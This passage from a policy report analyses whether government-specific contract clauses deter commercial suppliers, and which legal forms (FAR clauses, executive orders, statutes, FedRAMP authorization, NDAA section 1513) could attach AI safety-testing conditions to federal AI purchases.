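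## Evidence on whether government-specific clauses drive away commercial suppliers

Congress limited government clauses in commercial contracts, and authorized other transaction agreements, partly because it believed that special terms kept good companies from selling to the government. If frontier AI developers react the same way, agencies could lose access to the best models because of an AI safety clause. Most of the evidence on deterrence comes from the defense industry. Plenty of research suggests that government rules cost money and annoy sellers, but very little of it isolates the effect of contract clauses, and none tests a clause on AI safety.

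### The 18% estimate

In 1994 Deputy Secretary of Defense William Perry asked for an estimate of what the department's rules cost its suppliers. In response, Coopers & Lybrand's *The Department of Defense (DoD) Regulatory Cost Premium* (1994) estimated that regulation and oversight raised the prices the department paid by 18%. The consultants based the estimate on 10 contractor sites, where they asked managers how much each activity would cost if they could replace defense rules with the best commercial practices.

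GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (1996) gives reasons to doubt that the department could save nearly that much. The consultants counted the costs of the rules but not the benefits. Ten contractors in a later program looked for achievable savings and identified about $119 million on a cost base of $9.6 billion, or roughly 1%. Some of the rules made good business sense, and the companies would have adopted similar ones anyway. The department objected that the program was unfinished, but four of the 10 contractors were not actively looking for further large savings.

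The 18% figure is also weak evidence about deterrence, because the study covered only companies still selling to the department. The 10 most expensive requirements, which accounted for nearly half the premium, included quality standards, certified cost data, accounting systems and engineering drawings. Commercial purchases are now generally exempt from the cost and accounting rules.

GAO's explanation for the gap between 18% and 1% applies to AI. A clause adds costs only where it requires something the company wouldn't do anyway. Leading developers already test for dangerous capabilities, so the example testing clause would cost them much less than the tests themselves.

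### Counting the clauses

The Section 809 Panel, an advisory group that Congress set up to streamline defense purchasing, counted the government-specific clauses that could apply to commercial contracts. According to the Section 809 Panel's *Report of the Advisory Panel on Streamlining and Codifying Acquisition Regulations* (2018), the number rose from 57 in 1995 to 165 in 2017:

| | 1995 | 2017 |
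|---|---|---|
| From statutes | 57 | 122 |
| From executive orders | 0 | 20 |
| From agency policy | 0 | 23 |
| Total | 57 | 165 |
| FAR clauses that commercial prime contractors must flow down | 4 | 22 |

No single contract includes all 165, because contracting officers choose the ones that fit the purchase. The comparison may also exaggerate the growth, because the panel counted the defense requirements in one standard clause for 1995 but used a longer list for 2017 that also included solicitation provisions.

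The panel also checked how these requirements entered commercial contracts. It found that only 14 of the 80 FAR clauses had a written determination from the FAR Council, and that the other 66 met none of the criteria in section 1906. The criteria don't apply to clauses that carry out older laws or executive orders, and some of the 66 may be of that kind. Even so, the default exemption has evidently kept out fewer requirements than Congress intended, which is mildly encouraging for supporters of a safety clause.

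The panel believed that the combined burden of these clauses, rather than any particular one, discouraged commercial companies from selling to the department, but it did not measure how many had stayed away. If the panel was right, one more clause should make little difference to a seller, although the same argument would have applied to each clause officials added after 1995.

### What companies say

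For *Military Acquisitions* (2017), GAO interviewed 12 innovative companies that did not usually work with the Defense Department. Government-specific contract terms were one of six kinds of deterrent the companies described. The other five were complex procedures, worries about intellectual property, unstable budgets, slow contracting and inexperienced contracting staff.

One of the companies had compared preparing a defense proposal with preparing a commercial contract for a similar product. The defense proposal took 25 full-time employees 12 months and cost millions of dollars, while the commercial contract took three part-time employees two months and cost thousands. If the 25 employees worked on nothing else, the defense proposal needed at least 50 times as much labor. Most of this difference arose before the company had signed anything, so a shorter list of clauses might not have reduced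 it much.

GAO interviewed only 12 companies and had no comparison group of similar companies that did sell to the department, so its interviews cannot show how common each problem is or which problems change a company's decision.

Recent surveys have larger samples but ask people for opinions:

- For MITRE's *2026 State of Warfighting Acquisition Survey* (2026), a polling firm questioned 1,235 people in March 2026. About half worked in the private sector, and the rest were government staff, academics and others. Asked what made defense work hard for nontraditional contractors, 54% chose inflexible or complex procedures. But 77% thought that qualified companies of this kind were likely to take part anyway.
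- The National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), a trade group, asked companies about their most pressing problems. Stewart (2026), in *Vital Signs 2026*, reports that 66% named slow and complex procurement, 55% the budget process, and 50% the burden and risk of complying with contract requirements. The last figure had been only 23% a year earlier.
- In the same NDIA survey, 56% of companies said that process and paperwork were among the hardest parts of dealing with the government, and 33% named regulation, according to Schwartz (2026), in *Statement of Moshe Schwartz*.

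The jump from 23% to 50% is odd, since the government spent that year cutting rules. The department was also phasing in its cybersecurity certification standard, which may explain part of the increase. NDIA represents the companies that would benefit from lighter rules, and a survey of current suppliers tends to miss companies that stayed out of the market.

### Why suppliers actually left

The number of companies that sell to the Defense Department has fallen for years. In 2023 NDIA's president, David Norquist, told Congress that companies were deciding not to do business with the department, Federal News Network reported. *Is the Military Attracting New Companies?* (Bresler, Bresler and Lipa, 2026) puts the decline at almost 30%, from 67,797 vendors in fiscal year 2015 to 48,035 in 2024. It notes that contract data cannot show why a company left, but suggests compliance costs, slow purchasing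 and uncertain budgets as possible reasons. Hotels were the largest group of departing vendors by product code, and they probably did not leave because of contract clauses.

For *The “Shrinking” Defense Industrial Base*, Hyatt and Everhart (2024) emailed a survey to about 45,000 contractors that seemed to have stopped holding defense contracts, and got usable answers from 679. Of the respondents, 24% had stopped bidding because of something they disliked about working with the Defense Department. Another 19% were still bidding but held no current contract, and 11% had only ever expected a single sale. Hyatt and Everhart concluded that the usual counts of departing companies are inflated by about half.

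They then asked about the specific problems. Companies could give more than one reason, and 179 named at least one:

| Reason | Companies, out of 179 | Would the example testing clause make it worse? |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucracy | 81 | Somewhat, by adding reports |
| Cumbersome solicitations | 74 | Only if bids had to include test results |
| Cost and pricing rules | 23 | No |
| Accounting requirements | 22 | No |
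| Rules in the department's FAR supplement | 19 | Yes, if the clause was in that supplement |
| Cybersecurity requirements | 18 | Not directly, but they also make companies change how they work |
| Security clearances | 13 | Only if the tests were classified |
| Intellectual property | 1 | Possibly, if the summary revealed secret methods |

Bureaucracy and solicitations rank far above any kind of rule that a clause might contain. Companies could also write in their own reasons. The researchers grouped those answers into five categories, none of which concerned social or safety policies.

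This survey is the best available evidence on why suppliers leave, but it has serious limits. Only about 1% of the emails produced a response. Three-quarters of the companies had less than $5 million in annual revenue and fewer than 50 employees. The survey also could not reach companies that never sold to the department, and intellectual property may matter much more to them. GAO did find intellectual property concerns when it interviewed companies that mostly avoided defense work.

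Other transaction agreements (OTs) provide another rough test because they contain no FAR clauses. If the clauses were the main obstacle, many new suppliers should start with an OT, but Bresler and colleagues found that OTs made up a negligible share of new vendors' first contracts. This is evidence against the claim that the clauses deter suppliers, though it isn't conclusive. OTs are a small part of defense spending, and their records often name a consortium manager instead of the company that did the work.

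### A natural experiment with open competitions

The strongest causal study in this area is about how the government asks for technology. From 2018 the Air Force ran two kinds of contest for small research awards side by side. In conventional contests it described exactly what it wanted, such as a replacement for silver paint on aircraft, while in open ones companies could propose anything they thought it might need.

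*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared companies that narrowly won an award with companies that narrowly missed one. Because the two groups had almost the same scores, later differences between them were probably due to the award. The main sample covered 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019.

Winning an open award raised a company's chance of getting a later defense contract outside the program by 11.4 percentage points and its chance of getting venture capital investment by 12 points. A conventional award was worth about three times as much but had no positive effect on either. It did make companies more likely to win further awards from the same program, which the researchers regard as a sign of dependence on the program.

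This supports a broader idea behind the commercial preference, that the government often gets better technology when it does not dictate the product. The evidence about clauses is only indirect, because the Air Force changed how narrowly it described the topic, not the contract terms. The open contests also drew younger companies with less defense experience, so whatever terms those companies expected from the government did not stop them from applying.

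### Suppliers that stayed

The FAR Council expected section 889's use ban to make some commercial firms stop selling to the government, but nobody appears to have measured how many did.

Hyatt and Everhart's yearly figures allow a crude check of whether the use ban drove away defense contractors. The share that apparently left was 20.4% in fiscal year 2019, 21.4% in 2020 and 21.3% in 2021. The ban took effect in August 2020, near the end of that fiscal year, so a large rise in exits should have appeared in the figures for 2020 or 2021. The rate had already been rising by up to a percentage point a year, and it then leveled off. It jumped to 27.2% in 2022, but the researchers had only one later year of data to confirm those exits and think the figure is too high. The pandemic also disrupted these years, so a small effect cannot be ruled out.

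Several AI companies have also accepted government-specific costs to enter the federal market. They offer their models on cloud services that meet federal security standards, which most private customers do not require. But security accreditation applies to a particular service, and a developer can obtain it without changing how it builds its models.

AI companies' willingness to sell to the government for $1 or less in 2025 shows that they valued federal users more than immediate revenue. It is weaker evidence that they would accept government-specific clauses. A company may offer a low price partly because the sale brings few obligations, and might have refused the same price if the sale had come with a testing duty.

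### Whether a frontier developer would walk away

Small companies are sensitive to compliance costs because they have few sales to spread them over. Schwartz describes a company with an annual budget of $3 million that spent $100,000 on cybersecurity certification in 2025 and another $100,000 on the audit in 2026, more than 3% of its budget each year. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, $100,000 would be 0.001% of revenue.

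Large developers can therefore afford either to comply or to refuse. GSA says its AI agreements cover roughly 3.5 million federal employees. At ChatGPT Enterprise's old Schedule price of $191 per user per year, selling to all of them would bring in about $669 million a year. If four developers shared that equally, each would receive about $167 million, which is less than 2% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year. Classified work and heavy use by AI agents could make the federal market considerably larger.

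A developer that refused would lose that revenue, and its competitors would get the users, the experience with government work and probably the follow-on contracts. The developer would also be declining to promise the government something it tells the public it already does, which could be embarrassing.

How much a clause disrupts an agency's work depends on how many developers refuse it. If only one does, the agency can switch to another model, though staff may lose months of work built on the old one, as one FDA employee expected when HHS cut off Claude. If most of the leading developers refused, the agency would have to drop the clause or use worse models. Competitors that agreed to refuse together could face antitrust trouble, so each would have to decide without knowing what the others would do, which favors the government.

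The Anthropic dispute shows that a frontier developer will reject a contract term despite serious consequences, but the company wanted to preserve its limits on use, and compliance costs had little to do with its refusal. A safety clause would be most likely to provoke a similar refusal if it threatened a developer's control over its models, for example by giving officials access before release or a veto over updates. Developers might also refuse a clause that exposed them to prosecution over misreported test results.

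The clause might deter smaller AI companies more than the leading ones. A start-up without a safety team would have to build one, and a company that adapts an openly available model may be unable to get test results from the original developer. Agencies could then have fewer suppliers even if every leading developer signed.

On balance, the case is weak that a clause requiring frontier developers to follow their published frameworks and share their test results would drive them away. Their extra costs would be low, and the studies of departing suppliers mostly point to slow, complicated purchasing as the reason they left. Deterrence is more plausible if a clause requires government access to models before release or adds serious liability, but there is almost no direct evidence either way.

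GSA could gather some evidence by recording which AI sellers reject its new clause, withdraw products or raise prices when it updates their Schedule contracts. But this would mainly test a data-protection clause. A department such as HHS could run a better test by asking every developer in its next AI competition for two prices, one with a testing duty and one without. If several leading developers bid only on the version without the duty, or charged much more for the other, the claim that government-specific clauses deter suppliers would hold for that duty. If they all offered both at about the same price, it would be hard to defend an exemption on this ground. Sellers might inflate the price of the testing duty to discourage the government from adopting it, so the department should award at least some of the work with the duty included.

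## Ways of writing a safety condition so that it reaches these purchases

Most leading developers could afford a modest safety condition, but that matters only if the condition applies to what agencies actually buy. It can take at least seven legal forms:

| Form | Who can adopt it | How officials can waive or reverse it | Most likely legal challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR clause resting on regulation alone | The FAR Council | Agencies can waive it in commercial purchases; the Council can repeal it by rulemaking | A protest that it does not fit customary commercial practice |
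| FAR clause resting on an executive order | The president, then the Council | A later president can revoke the order | A lawsuit arguing that the president lacked the power |
| Clause in an agency supplement | One agency | The agency can withdraw it, by memo if it is only a deviation | The same protest as for a FAR clause based on regulation |
| Statute requiring a clause and overriding the commercial exemption | Congress | Only Congress can repeal it, though it may allow waivers | A dispute over what the wording covers |
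| Statute forbidding agencies to "procure or obtain" noncomplying models, including through OTs | Congress | The same | A claim that Congress unfairly singled out a company |
| Technical requirement | The buying agency | The agency can leave it out of the next purchase | A protest that it restricts competition more than the agency needs |
| Security authorization for the service | Officials who run the authorization program, within limits set by Congress | An agency official can accept the risk of an exception | A claim that safety tests go beyond the law on information security |

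### The limits of executive orders

An executive order seems the easiest way to get a strong clause, because the president can sign one without Congress and agencies cannot waive the resulting clause just because it departs from commercial practice. The usual legal basis is the Procurement Act of 1949, which lets the president issue policies he "considers necessary to carry out" the Act. Appeals courts disagree about how much authority this gives him.

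The most important recent cases concern COVID-19. In September 2021 President Biden told agencies to add a contract clause that led to a vaccination requirement for contractors' employees. The order covered subcontractors at every tier, except those that supplied only products. Several states and a construction trade group sued.

Judge Grant (2022), in *State of Georgia v. President of the United States*, explained why the Eleventh Circuit thought the contractor vaccination mandate was probably unlawful. The Act lets the president direct how agencies use the powers they already have, so the mandate was valid only if agencies could have required vaccination themselves. Agencies may set "output-related standards" for what they buy, but they may add restrictive conditions only to meet their own needs or where a law authorizes them. A health rule for contractors' workers in general did not qualify.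 The court also expected Congress to speak clearly before delegating a power of such economic and political significance.

The Fifth and Sixth Circuits also ruled against the mandate. Morrison Foerster (2023) reports that the Sixth Circuit held that the Act does not authorize a rule that "simply makes contractors more efficient." The Ninth Circuit upheld the mandate in 2023 but vacated its decision after Biden revoked the order. According to Holland & Knight (2024), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one in 2024 against Biden's minimum wage for contractors.

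The D.C. Circuit gives presidents more room by asking whether an order has a close enough "nexus" to economy and efficiency in procurement. In 1979 it upheld wage and price standards for contractors, and in 2003 it accepted an order that could well have raised the government's costs. The Tenth Circuit has followed this approach, and the Supreme Court has never settled the question, according to Arnold & Porter's *Federal Contractors Face New Compliance Risks, Litigation Possibilities Under DEI Executive Order* (2026).

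Even the stricter courts sometimes allow a demanding order. The Fifth Circuit upheld the minimum wage in 2025 because it saw the government as acting as a buyer rather than a regulator, Inside Government Contracts (2025) reported. In April 2026 the Eleventh Circuit declined to block an order requiring union agreements on federal construction projects of $35 million or more. The Congressional Research Service's *Project Labor Agreements and Executive Order 14063* (2026) notes that the order lets agencies make exceptions, for example when the requirement would substantially reduce the number of bidders. The court relied on those exceptions when it found no conflict with competition law. The challengers have asked the full court to rehear the case.

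Under these rulings, the content of an AI safety order would matter a great deal:

- A requirement to test whether the model leaks agency records is a standard for the product, tied to the agency's own needs. It should survive in any circuit.
- A requirement to test whether the model helps with biological attacks also concerns the product, which makes it easier to defend than vaccination. But most agencies do not need the test for their own work, so a strict court could reject it.
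- A requirement to keep a safety framework for all the company's models is closest to the vaccine mandate, because it governs how the company runs itself.

In the D.C. Circuit, the government could plausibly link a safety condition to efficiency by arguing that an undiscovered danger might force agencies to abandon a model mid-contract and pay for a replacement. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based in California, so they could sue in the Ninth Circuit instead.

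President Trump's order of March 26, 2026 shows how quickly this route can work. It gave agencies 30 days to add a clause banning "racially discriminatory DEI activities" (diversity, equity and inclusion) by contractors. By April officials had issued a FAR deviation to carry it out, according to Morgan Lewis' *GovCon Update* (2026). On October 14 a federal judge in Maryland declined to block the order, reading it as prohibiting only conduct that is already illegal (Wiessner, 2026, *US judge won’t block Trump order targeting DEI by federal contractors*). A safety order that only required developers to obey existing law could be defended on the same ground, but it would add little except new penalties.

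Companies can challenge individual purchases as well as the whole order. Builders successfully protested purchases that required union agreements. In a January 2025 case, the Court of Federal Claims found that agencies had ignored their own market research and simply cited the president's policy, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden Union Contracting Order Suffers Legal Setbacks But Endures*. An agency carrying out an AI safety order should therefore record why each purchase needs the tests.

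An order can also disappear quickly. Biden's vaccine order lasted 20 months, and courts blocked the mandate for most of that time.

### Statutes that restrict the agency

Congress can avoid the doubts about presidential power. If it wants a contract clause, it has to override the commercial exemption by name, and the clause would still not automatically apply to OTs. A ban modeled on section 889's product ban would go further, because it would bind the agency whatever kind of agreement it signed. An invented example combines the ban with an override:

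> **Example purchase ban.** Beginning one year after enactment, no executive agency may procure, obtain or use a frontier model, through a contract, other transaction agreement or any other means, unless the developer has published the results of tests for capabilities that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Notwithstanding sections 1906 and 1907 of title 41 and section 3452 of title 10, this section applies to commercial products, commercial services and commercially available off-the-shelf items.

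Because the ban applies to "use", it covers a model that an agency switches on under an existing contract. It also needs no flow-down clause, since the agency has to check the developer's results even when it buys from a reseller such as Carahsoft.

A safety condition's reach also depends on when it takes effect. The BIOSECURE Act, part of the 2026 defense act, bars agencies from buying equipment or services from certain biotechnology companies, but Crowell & Moring notes that the ban takes effect only after officials amend the FAR. Officials who disliked a safety ban written that way could delay it for years by not finishing the rule.

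Congress would probably allow waivers to a safety ban, as it did for the DeepSeek ban. According to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), the DeepSeek ban also covers AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea more generally, and the Secretary of Defense can make exceptions for purposes including research, training and counterterrorism. Similar waivers to a safety ban would let agencies study a dangerous model without opening it to all their staff.

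A ban by Congress would be difficult to challenge on constitutional grounds. Kaspersky and Huawei sued over the bans that named them, arguing that Congress had punished them without a trial, and both lost. A ban that set a general standard and named no company would be easier to defend.

### Security authorization as a gate

FedRAMP works without a contract clause. Federal law makes each agency responsible for the security of the systems it uses, and an agency official must authorize a system before staff can use it. FedRAMP lets agencies share much of that work. An assessor checks a cloud service against a common set of security controls, and other agencies can rely on the result. The agency needs the authorization regardless of the size of the purchase or who the seller is.

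Officials could add AI tests to those controls. The law is about protecting government information and systems, so it suits tests of whether a model leaks records or follows hidden instructions in a document it reads. A test of whether the model helps someone make a biological weapon falls outside that purpose, so Congress would probably have to widen the law first. The 2022 statute behind FedRAMP expires after five years, and Congress could make the change if it renews the statute.

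The gate also lets the agency official accept the risk of using a service with known weaknesses, and GSA's advice to agencies allows for cloud providers that are still getting authorization. If officials treated safety tests the same way, a developer's model could be in use across the government before anyone had seen the results.

A company that failed to get authorization would have no contract award to protest, so it would probably have to sue the officials in an ordinary federal court and show that their decision was unreasonable or beyond their powers. Judges tend to defer to agencies on technical security questions, but would be less likely to if the tests had little to do with security.

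### Section 1513, a live example

Congress has already ordered one condition on how AI suppliers behave. Section 1513 of the 2026 defense act requires the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for AI that the department acquires, then amend the DFARS, "or take other similar action," to make companies follow it (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The section covers poisoned training data, tampering, theft, insider threats and incident reporting. The strictest requirements are for the most capable systems and must give protection similar to that of national security systems.

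The section covers a model's weights, its training data and the methods used to develop it, so a developer might have to change security practices throughout its own laboratories. In that respect it is more demanding than the example testing clause, although it does not require tests for dangerous capabilities.

The text appears to cover commercial products, since it has no exemption for them and directs the secretary to consider the risks of "using commercial software." But it does not mention section 3452, so its clause is not guaranteed to be on the department's lists of clauses for commercial purchases. If the secretary left it off, a commercial seller could refuse the clause, and the department would have trouble explaining how it had carried out Congress's order.

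The section also covers OTs, though it does not use the term, because it applies to companies that enter into "a contract or other agreement" with the department. A DFARS clause would not apply to an OT, but the secretary could take "other similar action" by telling agreements officers to negotiate the same requirements.

Resellers are a bigger problem because the section covers a company only if it develops, deploys, stores or hosts the AI under its agreement with the department. If the department buys Claude from the reseller Carahsoft, Carahsoft has the agreement but may do none of those things, while Anthropic does them without an agreement with the department. Read literally, the section would then cover neither company. The secretary could try to fix this with a flow-down clause, although the limits on flow-down to commercial subcontracts might hinder that.

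The department does not seem to have carried out the section yet. No framework, proposed DFARS rule or status report appears to be public as of early December 2026. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that Congress set a deadline only for a status update, due on June 16, and not for the framework or the requirements. The framework is supposed to build on the department's cybersecurity certification program, which began with the defense act for fiscal year 2020 and was finished in the autumn of 2025. At that pace, AI companies would not face the new requirements until late 2031.

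A companion provision, section 1512, has firmer dates. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the department had 180 days to write a security policy for its own AI systems and until August 31 to report on threats and safeguards. In August, the Washington Examiner opinion article *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* (2026) described the report as still to come. Neither the policy nor the report appears to be public.

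### Seven forms and four purchases

The table shows whether each form would apply to four kinds of purchase. It assumes that the drafter did not exempt national security systems and that every clause includes a flow-down requirement.

| Form | Chatbot seats on the GSA Schedule | Model access through a cloud reseller | Defense prototype OT | Custom classified model under a FAR contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
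| FAR clause, regulation alone | Yes, unless an agency waives it | Uncertain | No | Yes |
| FAR clause, executive order | Yes, while the order stands | Uncertain | Uncertain | Yes, while the order stands |
| Agency supplement clause | Yes, if GSA adopts it | Uncertain | No | Yes, if the buying agency adopts it |
| Statute requiring a clause, with override | Yes | Uncertain | Probably not | Yes |
| Statute banning noncomplying models, naming OTs | Yes | Yes, if it covers use | Yes | Yes |
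| Technical requirement | Partly | Partly | Yes, if the developer agrees | Yes |
| Security authorization | Yes, for security tests | Uncertain | Usually | Only under separate rules for classified systems |

The cloud column lists clauses as uncertain for two reasons. The developer's standing agreement with Amazon or another cloud company may not count as a subcontract, so the clause might not flow down to the developer. The agency may also have signed its cloud contract before the clause existed. A broad definition of "subcontractor," like the one in GSA's AI clause, helps with the first problem but not the second.

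A safety condition in a security authorization might not reach a new model, because the authorization covers the cloud service. If the cloud company adds a model to an authorized service, officials might treat it as a routine update. They could remove the doubt by requiring a separate review of each frontier model.

An executive order could apply to an OT by directing the Defense Department to negotiate for the safety condition. The Procurement Act is a doubtful basis for controlling agreements that are not procurement contracts, but the president has authority over the department without it and could issue an order like Hegseth's on "any lawful use." The developer would still have to agree to the condition.

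A statute that requires a clause in "contracts" would probably not cover OTs. Such a statute looks like a law about procurement contracts and would usually be implemented through the FAR, even though the department's guide treats an OT as a contract in the general sense.

The entry for technical requirements is only "partly" for the two commercial purchases because the agency has to connect each test to its own use of the model. The authorization entry for the OT is "usually" because the department could try out a prototype on the company's computers with invented data, which might not need authorization. FedRAMP doesn't cover the classified model, but the officials responsible for classified systems have their own authorization process and could add the same tests to it.

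### The case against wider reach

A condition on every purchase would also cover some where it did no good, such as scheduling software built on an open model whose test results the seller cannot get. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others raised a related objection that GSA's clause might exclude open-source AI, as Will reported. A fairly simple solution is for a government laboratory to test each important open model, since anyone can download one, and publish the results for every seller to use.

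Cost is a more general objection. Congress recognized it in section 1513 by requiring the secretary to weigh the costs of slowing AI development against the security benefits. Supporters can answer that compliance can also benefit companies. The law firm Freshfields argues that those that prepared early for the department's security rules gained a competitive edge. That offers large developers some reassurance, but it leaves other companies at a disadvantage, including start-ups that could not afford to prepare.

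Delay may be the strongest practical objection. Suppose a developer releases a new model every three months and the government takes four months to approve each one. Agencies would always be at least one release behind, and two behind for one month in every three. That could make the government less safe if attackers were using the newest model to find flaws in government software.

Officials could reduce the delay by accepting the developer's own results on the day of release and checking them afterward. They could also set a short deadline, after which agencies could use the model provisionally. Both give up some protection, since agencies could be using a dangerous model before anyone outside the company had tested it. The example purchase ban requires only published results, so it avoids most of the delay but would let weak tests through.

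Some opponents worry most that presidents will use safety conditions for political ends. Biden used purchasing power to promote vaccination and Trump used it against DEI programs, and both relied on the same 1949 Act. If courts let a president require AI developers to test their models for biological weapons risks, a later president could use the precedent to demand models that favor his views. Under an authorization requirement like FedRAMP, officials could also quietly delay approving a company they disliked and blame technical problems.

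Supporters can reply that officials already have this power. The administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products without relying on a safety clause, and GSA's AI clause lets the government assess models for "unsolicited ideological content." Leaving out a safety condition would not take those tools away. The reply is only partly convincing, because a new condition would give officials one more tool, with a more respectable purpose.

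It would help more if Congress named the dangers to test for, had technical experts set the standards, and gave a rejected company written reasons and a quick appeal. The California ruling for Anthropic suggests that courts will enforce such limits when they are in the statute, but the D.C. Circuit's decision a month later shows that companies cannot rely on this. A narrowly worded law that lists today's dangers may also leave out those that appear in three years.

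Another objection, one of principle, is that if untested models endanger the public, Congress should regulate every developer directly. A purchasing condition does not apply to a company that never sells to the government, and it makes contracting officers enforce a policy that has little to do with their purchases. Supporters can answer this only in part, by saying that a purchasing law may be easier to pass than general regulation and that the government should not pay for models it would not want others to use untested.
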